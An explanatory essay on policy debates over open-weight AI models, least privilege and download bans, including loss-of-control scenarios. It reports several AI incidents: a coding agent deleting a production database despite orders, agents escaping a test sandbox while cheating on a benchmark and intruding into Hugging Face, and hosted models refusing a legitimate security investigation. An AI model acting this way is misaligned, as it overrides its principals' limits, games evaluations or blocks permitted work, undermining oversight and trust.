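# Restricting Access to Advanced Autonomous AI Models: Least Privilege and Bans on Downloading Weights

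## What access to an AI model means and how control could be lost

Restrictions on access to AI models are rules about who may use, download or modify a model, and about what the model itself may access while it works. Debate over them has intensified because the newest models can carry out long tasks, use tools and obtain resources with little supervision, and some researchers fear that people could lose the ability to direct or stop such a model. Some people want to ban anyone from downloading the most capable models, while others want to publish them. Intermediate proposals would base access on what tests show a model can do, and would give every model only the tools and authority its task needs. The proposals overlap, and many people support more than one.

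### Weights, training and use

A current AI model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights: the developer feeds the network text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error so that the next output is closer to the target. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is a set of files. Running it on a new input, called inference, doesn't change the weights and takes far less hardware than training. So anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the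 data, staff or money that its developer needed.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behavior of an existing model. Developers use it to turn a raw pre-trained network into a useful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. It is cheap compared with pre-training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on the outputs of R1, a stronger model from the same developer. Training one model on another's outputs so that it gains similar abilities is called distillation. The low cost helps everyone who has the weights, including people who want to remove the refusals. A model made by modifying published weights is called a derivative, and the original developer has no technical means of controlling it.

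A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from doing something harmful. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to screen requests and answers. The filters run in the software around the model, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests to those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. (Most such models are not strictly open source, since their developers keep the training data and code.) Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that starts with models no outsider can use, then moves to apps and programming interfaces, then to interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights, and finally to downloads. Structured access means opening some of these supervised interfaces to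 chosen users on stated terms. The big step on the scale is the last one, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights have left the developer's servers.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This definition doesn't specify how severe the situation must be or how long it must last, and official definitions differ on both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses nearly the same wording. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For example, in 2025 a coding agent wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That accident counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the European wording, but not under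 the stricter definition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to bring order to this. They work at Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and kept the 12 for which they could estimate an economic cost. From these they drew three degrees:

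- **Deviation** is a small failure that people can contain easily. The wiped database belongs here, as does a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline.
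- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None falls under deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. The categories are useful, but the graph behind them uses the same economic estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It therefore cannot separate a huge accident that ends in an hour from a smaller one that nobody can stop. This matters for questions of access because whether someone can still shut the model off mainly affects persistence.

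Loss of control is a concern only for models with advanced autonomous capabilities, meaning those that can carry out long tasks, obtain resources or do AI research with little human help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, lists abilities that could undermine control. These include acting and planning alone, evading oversight, persuasion, earning or seizing money and computing power, cyberattacks and AI research. Bengio and colleagues add deception, awareness of being tested, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. Nobody has settled which combination of these abilities, or what level of each, would be enough to undermine control.

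Researchers have measured the first of these abilities, long independent work, more closely than most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "50% time horizon", which is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet sustain autonomous operation but could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Part of the increase comes from the change in measure,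 since succeeding half the time is easier than succeeding reliably, but most of it is probably real.

Autonomy takes more than completing long tasks, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Singapore Consensus*, which predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, said that AI abilities at the time fell short of what loss of control would require. It also said that control could be lost without a model escaping, because people can deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that some agents already earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own running.

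Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Rules on access mostly affect opportunity. They also affect tendency, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can change how it tends to behave.

### Who reaches the model, and what the model reaches

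Access can mean people's access to the model, which covers who may use, copy or modify it, or the model's own access to the world, including files, networks, money and other machines. People often conflate the two in debates, but either can be restricted without the other. A company may guard its weights closely and still let the model operate freely on its internal network, while a hobbyist may run a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection.

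Stix and colleagues distinguish between two aspects of a model's own access, affordances and permissions. Affordances are the tools, connections and resources through which a system can affect the world. Permissions are the authorizations that determine which of these it may use, and how. For example, a bank's agent might have a connection to the payment system as an affordance, but permission only to read balances.

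The best-known rule for setting permissions is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They revised a principle published the year before, and gave the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. They were writing about shared computers, such as an airline's system in which a reservation agent might have authority to book and cancel seats but not to print the passenger list.

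Their main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Both reasons apply even when nobody knows beforehand which program will go wrong. That is much of the rule's appeal for AI, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will do. Current usage adds that access should end when the task does. The 1975 wording covers users as well as programs, so least privilege can also be a reason to restrict who has access to a model, though in the AI debate it mostly concerns what the model itself may access.

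### One model in three arrangements

Suppose a company has trained a model that can run a software project for a week, rent servers and find security holes. The company could publish the weights, or keep them private and offer a chat service that only returns text. It could also host an agent that does one job, such as fixing bugs in a single customer's code, with access only to that code.

| Can the company still... | Published weights | Hosted chat | Hosted agent, narrow permissions |
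|---|---|---|---|
| monitor use? | No | Yes, requests and answers | Yes, and actions too |
| limit use? | Only through license terms | Yes | Yes, action by action |
| revoke access? | No | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes, if it also cancels the agent's passwords and keys |
| correct the model? | Only for people who choose to update | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though past actions stand |
| shut it down? | No | Yes | Yes, if nothing it started runs elsewhere |

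A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over both kinds of access, because each downloader decides who else gets a copy and what the model may access. Downloaders can apply least privilege strictly, but the company cannot make them do so. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users but does not remove copies that people have already stored. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and found that computer systems with such control were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. A license for published weights is a string of this kind, but it depends on the law rather than on anything in the files.

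With hosted chat, the company keeps all five powers, within limits. It can monitor the text but not what a user does with it afterwards. If the model writes a program and the user runs it at home, closing the user's account does not stop the program.

The hosted agent can do more in the world than the chat service can, so even with narrow permissions it is not clearly safer. It is safer than the same agent with broad permissions, as long as the narrow permissions stay in force. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that finding out whether a user can open a file also requires checking whether that user can change the list of people allowed to open it, and then who can change the rules for changing the list. An agent that fixes bugs in the code that sets its own permissions therefore has more access than anyone meant to give it. If an agent has used a customer's account to start a job on a rented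 server, the company's off switch may not stop that job.

### What the positions disagree about

A simple sum shows where the disagreement lies. The numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing.

Harm avoided by withholding the weights = added probability of loss of control from release × size of the harm × chance that the weights stay withheld and unmatched

Suppose that releasing a model's weights would add 0.5 percentage points to the probability of loss of control, that loss of control would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that the weights have a 60% chance of staying withheld and unmatched, meaning that nobody else publishes an equally capable model. Withholding them then avoids an expected 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 3 units of harm. If withholding also deprives society of 2 units of research, competition and other benefits, it is worthwhile. If release would add only 0.2 points,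 withholding avoids 1.2 units of harm and is not worthwhile. Even if the weights were certain to stay withheld and unmatched, the harm avoided would then be 2 units, equal to the benefits lost.

People who would forbid downloads tend to give high estimates for both the added probability of harm and its size. Someone who thinks strict loss of control is a real possibility will set the harm far above 1,000, so even a very small probability is enough to justify a ban. Advocates of publication doubt that release adds much to what existing models already make possible, or that the weights would stay withheld and unmatched for long, and they give a higher estimate of the benefits lost by withholding them. Those who would match access to tested capability expect the answer to differ between models, so they want each model tested before deciding.

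Least privilege is hard to assess by counting only the danger that releasing a model's weights adds. A hosted model with broad permissions poses its own danger, and withholding the weights does not reduce it.

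## The case for forbidding download and modification

A ban on downloading and modifying advanced models could cover five activities. They involve different people, and a ban is much less effective against some of them once copies of the weights are circulating.

| Activity | Who would have to comply | What a ban can still do once copies are out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer | Nothing for that model |
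| Downloading them | Hosting sites and every user | Make copies harder to find |
| Fine-tuning a model or merging it with another | Anyone with a copy | Stop jobs large enough to notice |
| Hosting derivatives | Model libraries and cloud companies | Close the large public services |
| Selling fine-tuning as a service | Whoever runs the service | Close the service or supervise it |

(Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It needs very little computing power.)

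A ban on modification works well only while a single party holds the weights. That party can refuse to fine-tune the model, or check a customer's training data and test the result. Once thousands of people have the files, any of them can modify the model in private without anyone's help. A ban on modification therefore depends on an earlier ban on publication.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would limit how much existing models can be modified. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. The draft counts fine-tuning as training and forbids anyone to use more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to further train a model that predates the treaty. They concede that governments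 cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can stop large modifications, which need many chips.

The limit is less strict than it looks because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored (the H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). By the treaty's figures, such a cluster performs 10²² operations in about a week, so it could reach the limit in about ten weeks. Small modifications need far less computing power than the limit allows. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 critique of access restrictions, points out that removing a model's refusals takes a negligible amount.

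*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also objects that people can modify a model without downloading it. It cites an experiment in which the same fine-tuning attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which users can access only through OpenAI's servers. A consistent ban would therefore have to cover fine-tuning services, or at least require companies to supervise them, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. The objection is a better reason to include these services in a ban than to allow downloads.

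Proposals also differ on which models to forbid. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly more capable than GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and called any such ban a big mistake. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, criticized proposals to keep Americans from using open models developed in China. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would ban only models that have failed a safety assessment and considers a general ban a terrible idea. If the concern is loss of control, restricting models by capability or assessment makes more sense than restricting them by country, since we can infer little from a model's origin about whether people could lose control of it.

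### The argument for acting before release

The case for a ban has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.
2. Some of the people who download a model will run it without precautions.
3. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so governments cannot easily supervise everyone who does.
4. A sufficiently autonomous model at large might keep itself running.
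5. Therefore, if a model is dangerous enough, someone has to prevent its release, because later measures will probably fail.

The argument that open release is irreversible predates the models now in dispute. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), written when GPT-4 and Llama 2 were new, argued that open release has no "undo" function. If a developer corrects a flaw, people who want to exploit it have no reason to install the update. The paper also warned that tests done before release might not apply to the model people later use, since users could fine-tune it.

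Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that developers should not publish some future models, "at least not initially". They thought such models might become safe to publish later, as safeguards improved and society became more resilient. They mostly feared that people would use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and they called self-copying models a more speculative danger. Loss of control later became a larger part of the argument.

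Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aim to make open-weight models safer, not to prevent their release, yet they begin *Deep Ignorance* by quoting the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on this point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that when many applications use the same few published models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in many places at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the management of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the files and their risks cross borders.

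### "The Closing Window"

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The paper lists 15 developments that could remove that option and rates how reversible each one is. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new approaches to AI that need much less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of autonomous models. Losing track of existing AI chips is rated only "difficult" to reverse. These ratings are Barnett's judgments, not measurements, but the ones about release are hard to dispute.

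Much of the paper depends on the difference between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few in a single cluster to run. The weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Governments can therefore find the places where companies train such models much more easily than the places where people might run them.

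Barnett argues that even an unreleased model creates a lasting problem, because its developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, inferring data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If only a limited group has received the weights, authorities may be able to intervene before the weights spread further, but confirming that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

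An autonomous model may copy itself, in addition to being copied by people. Barnett describes systems that could replicate autonomously and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some might spread widely but do little damage. If one were catastrophically dangerous, however, the available countermeasures would be drastic. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down global internet infrastructure, and notes that shielded data centers might survive the pulses.

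Barnett goes further than a ban on downloads, concluding that not training such models at all would be far less burdensome than containing them. Containing a dangerous model requires monitoring what people run, even on small clusters, while preventing one requires monitoring only large training runs. Even if a download ban succeeded, the developer would still have the model, and rival governments would be unsure who else had it. Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, require companies to report what their models can do, and pursue diplomacy, above all between the US and China. These recommendations don't include a ban on downloads, but the paper supports one as a second line of defense, for models trained despite the advice not to train them.

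### Operators who take no precautions

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the people who run the models. Most research on controlling AI assumes that an organization wants to keep control of its system and will take at least basic precautions. That assumption may be reasonable for a large developer, but it is much less reasonable for everyone who can download a model's weights. In April 2023, for example, an anonymous developer set up an early AI agent, named it ChaosGPT, and told it to destroy humanity, though nothing came of it.

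In 2024, the post's author asked several researchers why they worried less about open models than about those inside the leading companies. The most common answer was that dangerous behavior would appear first in the companies' more capable closed models, giving the world time to react. The author doubts this because companies might not report what they saw, researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning, and governments have not committed to acting on one. The author also argues that if a single developer kept publishing powerful models, everyone could download them, so restraint by all the others would make little difference.

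A little arithmetic shows why the number of operators matters. If each of N operators has a probability p of losing control of a model in a given year, and their failures are independent, then

Probability of at least one loss of control = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each operator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure each year. The annual chance of at least one failure is then about 10% with 10,000 operators and about 63% with 100,000. Real failures would not be independent, since everyone who runs the same model shares its flaws, and careless operators would fail more often than careful ones. Still, a risk that looks negligible for one company can become substantial when anybody may run the model.

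The calculation is about incidents, though, and an incident does not necessarily become a catastrophe. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on control techniques argued that the world is better off if more powerful developers keep control of their own models, even if other people run misaligned ones without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against the others and compete with them for resources. If that is right, one careless operator is not enough to cause a disaster.

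The same author replied to this kind of argument in February 2026, in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. The paper argues that open models had trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, and that using superior AI to neutralize every threat from open models would require worldwide surveillance that no country could set up alone. The reply is only partly convincing, because defenders would only have to stop the models that got out of control, not find every careless user. How difficult that would be depends on how quickly such a model could spread, which is unknown.

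Neither post advocates a ban. Their author calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods, and doubts that governments could agree on global restrictions and enforce them in time. Someone can consider careless operators a serious problem and still expect a ban to fail.

### Which premises depend on capability

Ordinary software also has careless users and releases that cannot be undone. Nobody can recall every copy of a published web browser, and many people never install its security fixes. We accept this because the damage from a bad browser is tolerable. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release permanent, but it does not settle whether publishing a particular model is a mistake.

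A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year, whereas publication can't be undone. This is a reason to wait if the developer might learn something important about the model in the meantime. For a model that only translates text, there is little to learn that would justify the delay.

The gap between training and running exists for harmless models too. A dangerous model differs from a translation program in how much damage it could do when someone runs it carelessly, and in whether it could then keep itself running. Both depend on the model's capabilities, so the case for a ban is only as strong as the evidence that a particular model has those capabilities and that publishing it would add to the danger from models people can already use.

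Running a downloaded model also takes hardware. The chipmaker AMD (2026) showed that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose files take up 1.56 terabytes, runs on eight of its GPUs. So Barnett's 1 terabyte is already too low for the largest open models, but "a few GPUs" is still right. For serving many users, Kimi K3's developer recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Northflank. The model's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is free to download, but few people could run it at home. Even with its weights compressed to four bits each, it needs about 1.4 terabytes, more than a single consumer machine can handle, according to 问舟's (2026) report for a Chinese technology site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

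Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. But the draft MIRI treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits the memory of such clusters to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 9% too large to fit, so under the treaty inspectors would monitor any cluster that could hold the whole model in its chips' memory. However, the model would fit within the limit if it were compressed slightly more, and so would a smaller model with similar abilities.

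If a dangerous model needed a large data center to run, the argument for banning downloads would be much weaker. Most people with the weights could not use them, cloud companies could refuse to run them, and an escaped model would have few places to run. Governments could then concentrate on who runs the model instead of who has a copy. MacCarthy relies on a similar point, arguing that users need either a platform that distributes the files or a cloud company that runs them, and that US law can reach both. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, is less hopeful about stopping distribution because the files spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks in many countries.

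In another comment on the 2025 post, a reader noted that open weights give a weak group the model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. Someone replied that instructions for a weapon take only a trivial amount of computing. Both are probably right, and the limit on computing power matters more for loss of control than for weapons advice, because an autonomous model would need to run for a long time, perhaps in many copies. This protection may not last, because published weights remain available as chips get cheaper and developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

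### Precaution without a known danger point

A precautionary rule could justify banning almost anything if nobody knows where the danger begins. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is open to this objection because it includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A broad reading might cover any good programming assistant. The same reasoning could have stopped the 2023 release of Llama 2, which did not cause people to lose control of AI.

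Barnett replies that the danger point may become clear only after it has passed. Nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, or reliably measure whether it could set off the development of something much more dangerous. A government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late to act.

Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, gives this reply some support. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that in February 2025 researchers released about 1,000 worked examples of reasoning that anyone could use to cheaply turn the model into one that reasons at length before answering. Nobody could have done that when the model came out, so tests at the time would have missed this potential. The commenter concluded that rules should consider how much computing power went into a published model, and not only what people can currently get it to do.

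This shows that a clean test result does not prove a model safe. But the same point would have applied to Llama 2, so a government cannot use it to decide where to set a limit. The MIRI proposals do set limits. Barnett does not consider existing systems catastrophically dangerous, and would let people keep running them. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would prefer a limit based on capability, but say that nobody can predict capability well enough, and they describe their numbers as guesses. A guess can be a sensible basis for policy when the possible harm is extreme, but people who think extinction is unlikely have little reason to accept this one.

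Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, recommends waiting to campaign for a ban. Its author expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but thinks governments will act quickly after a first small disaster, such as a costly wave of hacking, and that campaigning before then would waste political capital. The exception is takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it could win, so no small disaster would come first. To guard against takeover by an open model, the author relies on closed models, which are roughly six months ahead and could give people warning and help them prepare. This works only if the closed models are themselves under control, which the author says nobody yet knows how to ensure.

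## The case for publishing weights

Most people who want developers to keep publishing weights accept that nobody can recall weights once they are published. Their best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 24, 2026, that Microsoft organized. The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response because openness spreads the benefits of AI and may make AI safer. They ask the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

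### Who signed, and why then

The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior US officials then discussed sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The head of the White House science office accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling a model made by Anthropic, an American company that keeps its weights closed. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

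Reports disagree about the number of signatories because the list kept growing. The first version, which Nvidia posted on July 24, has 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, joined over the following weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX also signed late. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the number as 235 on August 2. Microsoft put it at more than 270 on August 3, and its list has 273 names. Anthropic's is not among them. (Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that started on July 27, has also passed 230 members, so the two are easy to confuse.)

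Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, so motive is little help in judging who is right. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, that several other signatories build open models, and that the closed developers would gain if Washington blocked their Chinese rivals.

### Scrutiny and defense

The signatories' main safety argument is that outsiders find faults that a developer misses. Someone testing a hosted model usually sees only its answers, while someone with the weights can examine what happens inside the network, fine-tune the model to see which behaviors return, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed developers regularly retire models, which makes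 repeating experiments on them impossible.

The letter's comparison with open-source software only partly holds, though. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can often see which line to change, but nobody can locate a fault in a model by reading its billions of weights. Answering some questions, such as where a bias came from, also requires the training data, which developers of open models rarely publish. Since some people will keep the uncorrected version, scrutiny of a published model is most useful for improving the next one.

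A recent break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of open models, is a good example of the argument from defense. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To investigate, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. Hosted models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

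This is strong evidence that defenders should have some capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence against restricting the most advanced models, since GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the job. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could offer vetted investigators an account with fewer refusals, although the investigators would then have to send it their data. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* says that most corporate security teams lack the chips and skills to do what Hugging Face did, and that attackers can use the same models without refusals.

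Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader objection on July 27. He agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control, but sees no reason to assume that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even when everything goes well.

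Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, published the same day, responds to objections of this kind by arguing that closed systems carry the same risks and that determined attackers will find powerful AI anyway. It recommends combining openness with strong safeguards, rigorous testing and quick repairs. The post is almost entirely about cybersecurity, where this is a reasonable answer because a company can send out a software fix in days. It doesn't answer the point about biology, because nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from access probably depends on how fast defenders in each field can act on what they learn.

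### Dependence, power and privacy

If thousands of businesses rely on two or three providers, an outage, a breach or a bad decision at one provider can affect many of them at once, which the signatories call a single point of failure. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk of uniformity to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors that exposed a huge number of computers because so many had the same chips. People can adapt open models in different ways, so those models should fail in less similar ways. The effect is limited because adapted versions of one popular model still share most of its weights and probably many of its flaws.

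Closed models can also fail without outsiders knowing why. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but still could not identify the model behind it when it published its disclosure on July 16. OpenAI keeps its best models closed and still lost control of these agents, so keeping weights private does not guarantee control.

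Control by a few companies may be dangerous even when no system fails. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues consider this serious as models come to shape what people read and how they communicate. With open weights, other people can set different rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper about making open models safer, also warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

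The economic argument for publishing weights is that it increases competition. A business that can download a model can change cloud providers, refuse a price increase, or use a cheap specialized model for routine work. But publication increases competition in only part of the market. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, already too much for most newcomers, and they doubt that open models will reduce concentration among chipmakers.

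When weights are published, a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines instead of sending confidential records to another company. Local developers can also fine-tune the model on text in a language that a large company has little commercial reason to serve, as the makers of Taiwan LLM did. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but usually with more restrictions and at a higher price.

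### Marginal risk

Defenders of openness want governments to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds given what people or models could already do without it. A model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds almost no risk if those facts are on Wikipedia, but it adds some risk if it also corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes and no website or existing model does that.

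Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into six steps and worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person and could run on a phone. They then reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This shows a lack of evidence for added risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

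Their framework covers deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The table's middle column summarizes their answers for software flaws, and the last column extends the steps to an agent that nobody can stop.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | A runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or states use a model to find flaws to exploit | The model keeps working after its operator tries to stop it |
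| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Hosted agents can escape too |
| Existing defenses | Defenders use similar tools and fix flaws first | The developer can shut off a hosted model |
| Added risk from publication | Low in 2024, with no known successful attacks using open models | More operators, some careless, and no central off switch |
| New defenses | Models help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Cloud companies can refuse to run the agent, if they recognize it |
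| Main uncertainty | Whether defenders keep access to the best tools | How quickly the agent could spread |

The choice of baseline matters more when the concern is a runaway agent. An open model may add little risk if it writes harmful code that a hosted model can already write. But two equally capable agents pose different risks of loss of control if a company can shut one of them off and nobody can shut off the other. For this risk, matching an existing model's capability means adding little risk only if people can already download the existing model.

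Small increases in risk can also compound over a series of releases. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk that existed before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without the numbers. Regulators can avoid this buildup by also limiting total risk.

The marginal risk test is popular, but people seldom carry it out in full. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure of openness. In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* applied the test to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, comparing it with three Chinese open models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The comparison mainly tested whether gpt-oss advanced biological and cyber capabilities,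 so it provides little evidence about loss of control. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still lacked systematic comparisons with existing tools and models.

### The US government's 2024 finding and policy since

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took on the task and received 332 public comments. In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. The risks it considered included models that could evade human control through deception.

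In its report's background chapter, NTIA defines marginal risk more strictly than most advocates do, counting a risk only if it exceeds the risks from closed models, other technologies, and weights that are already public. It adds that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another one.

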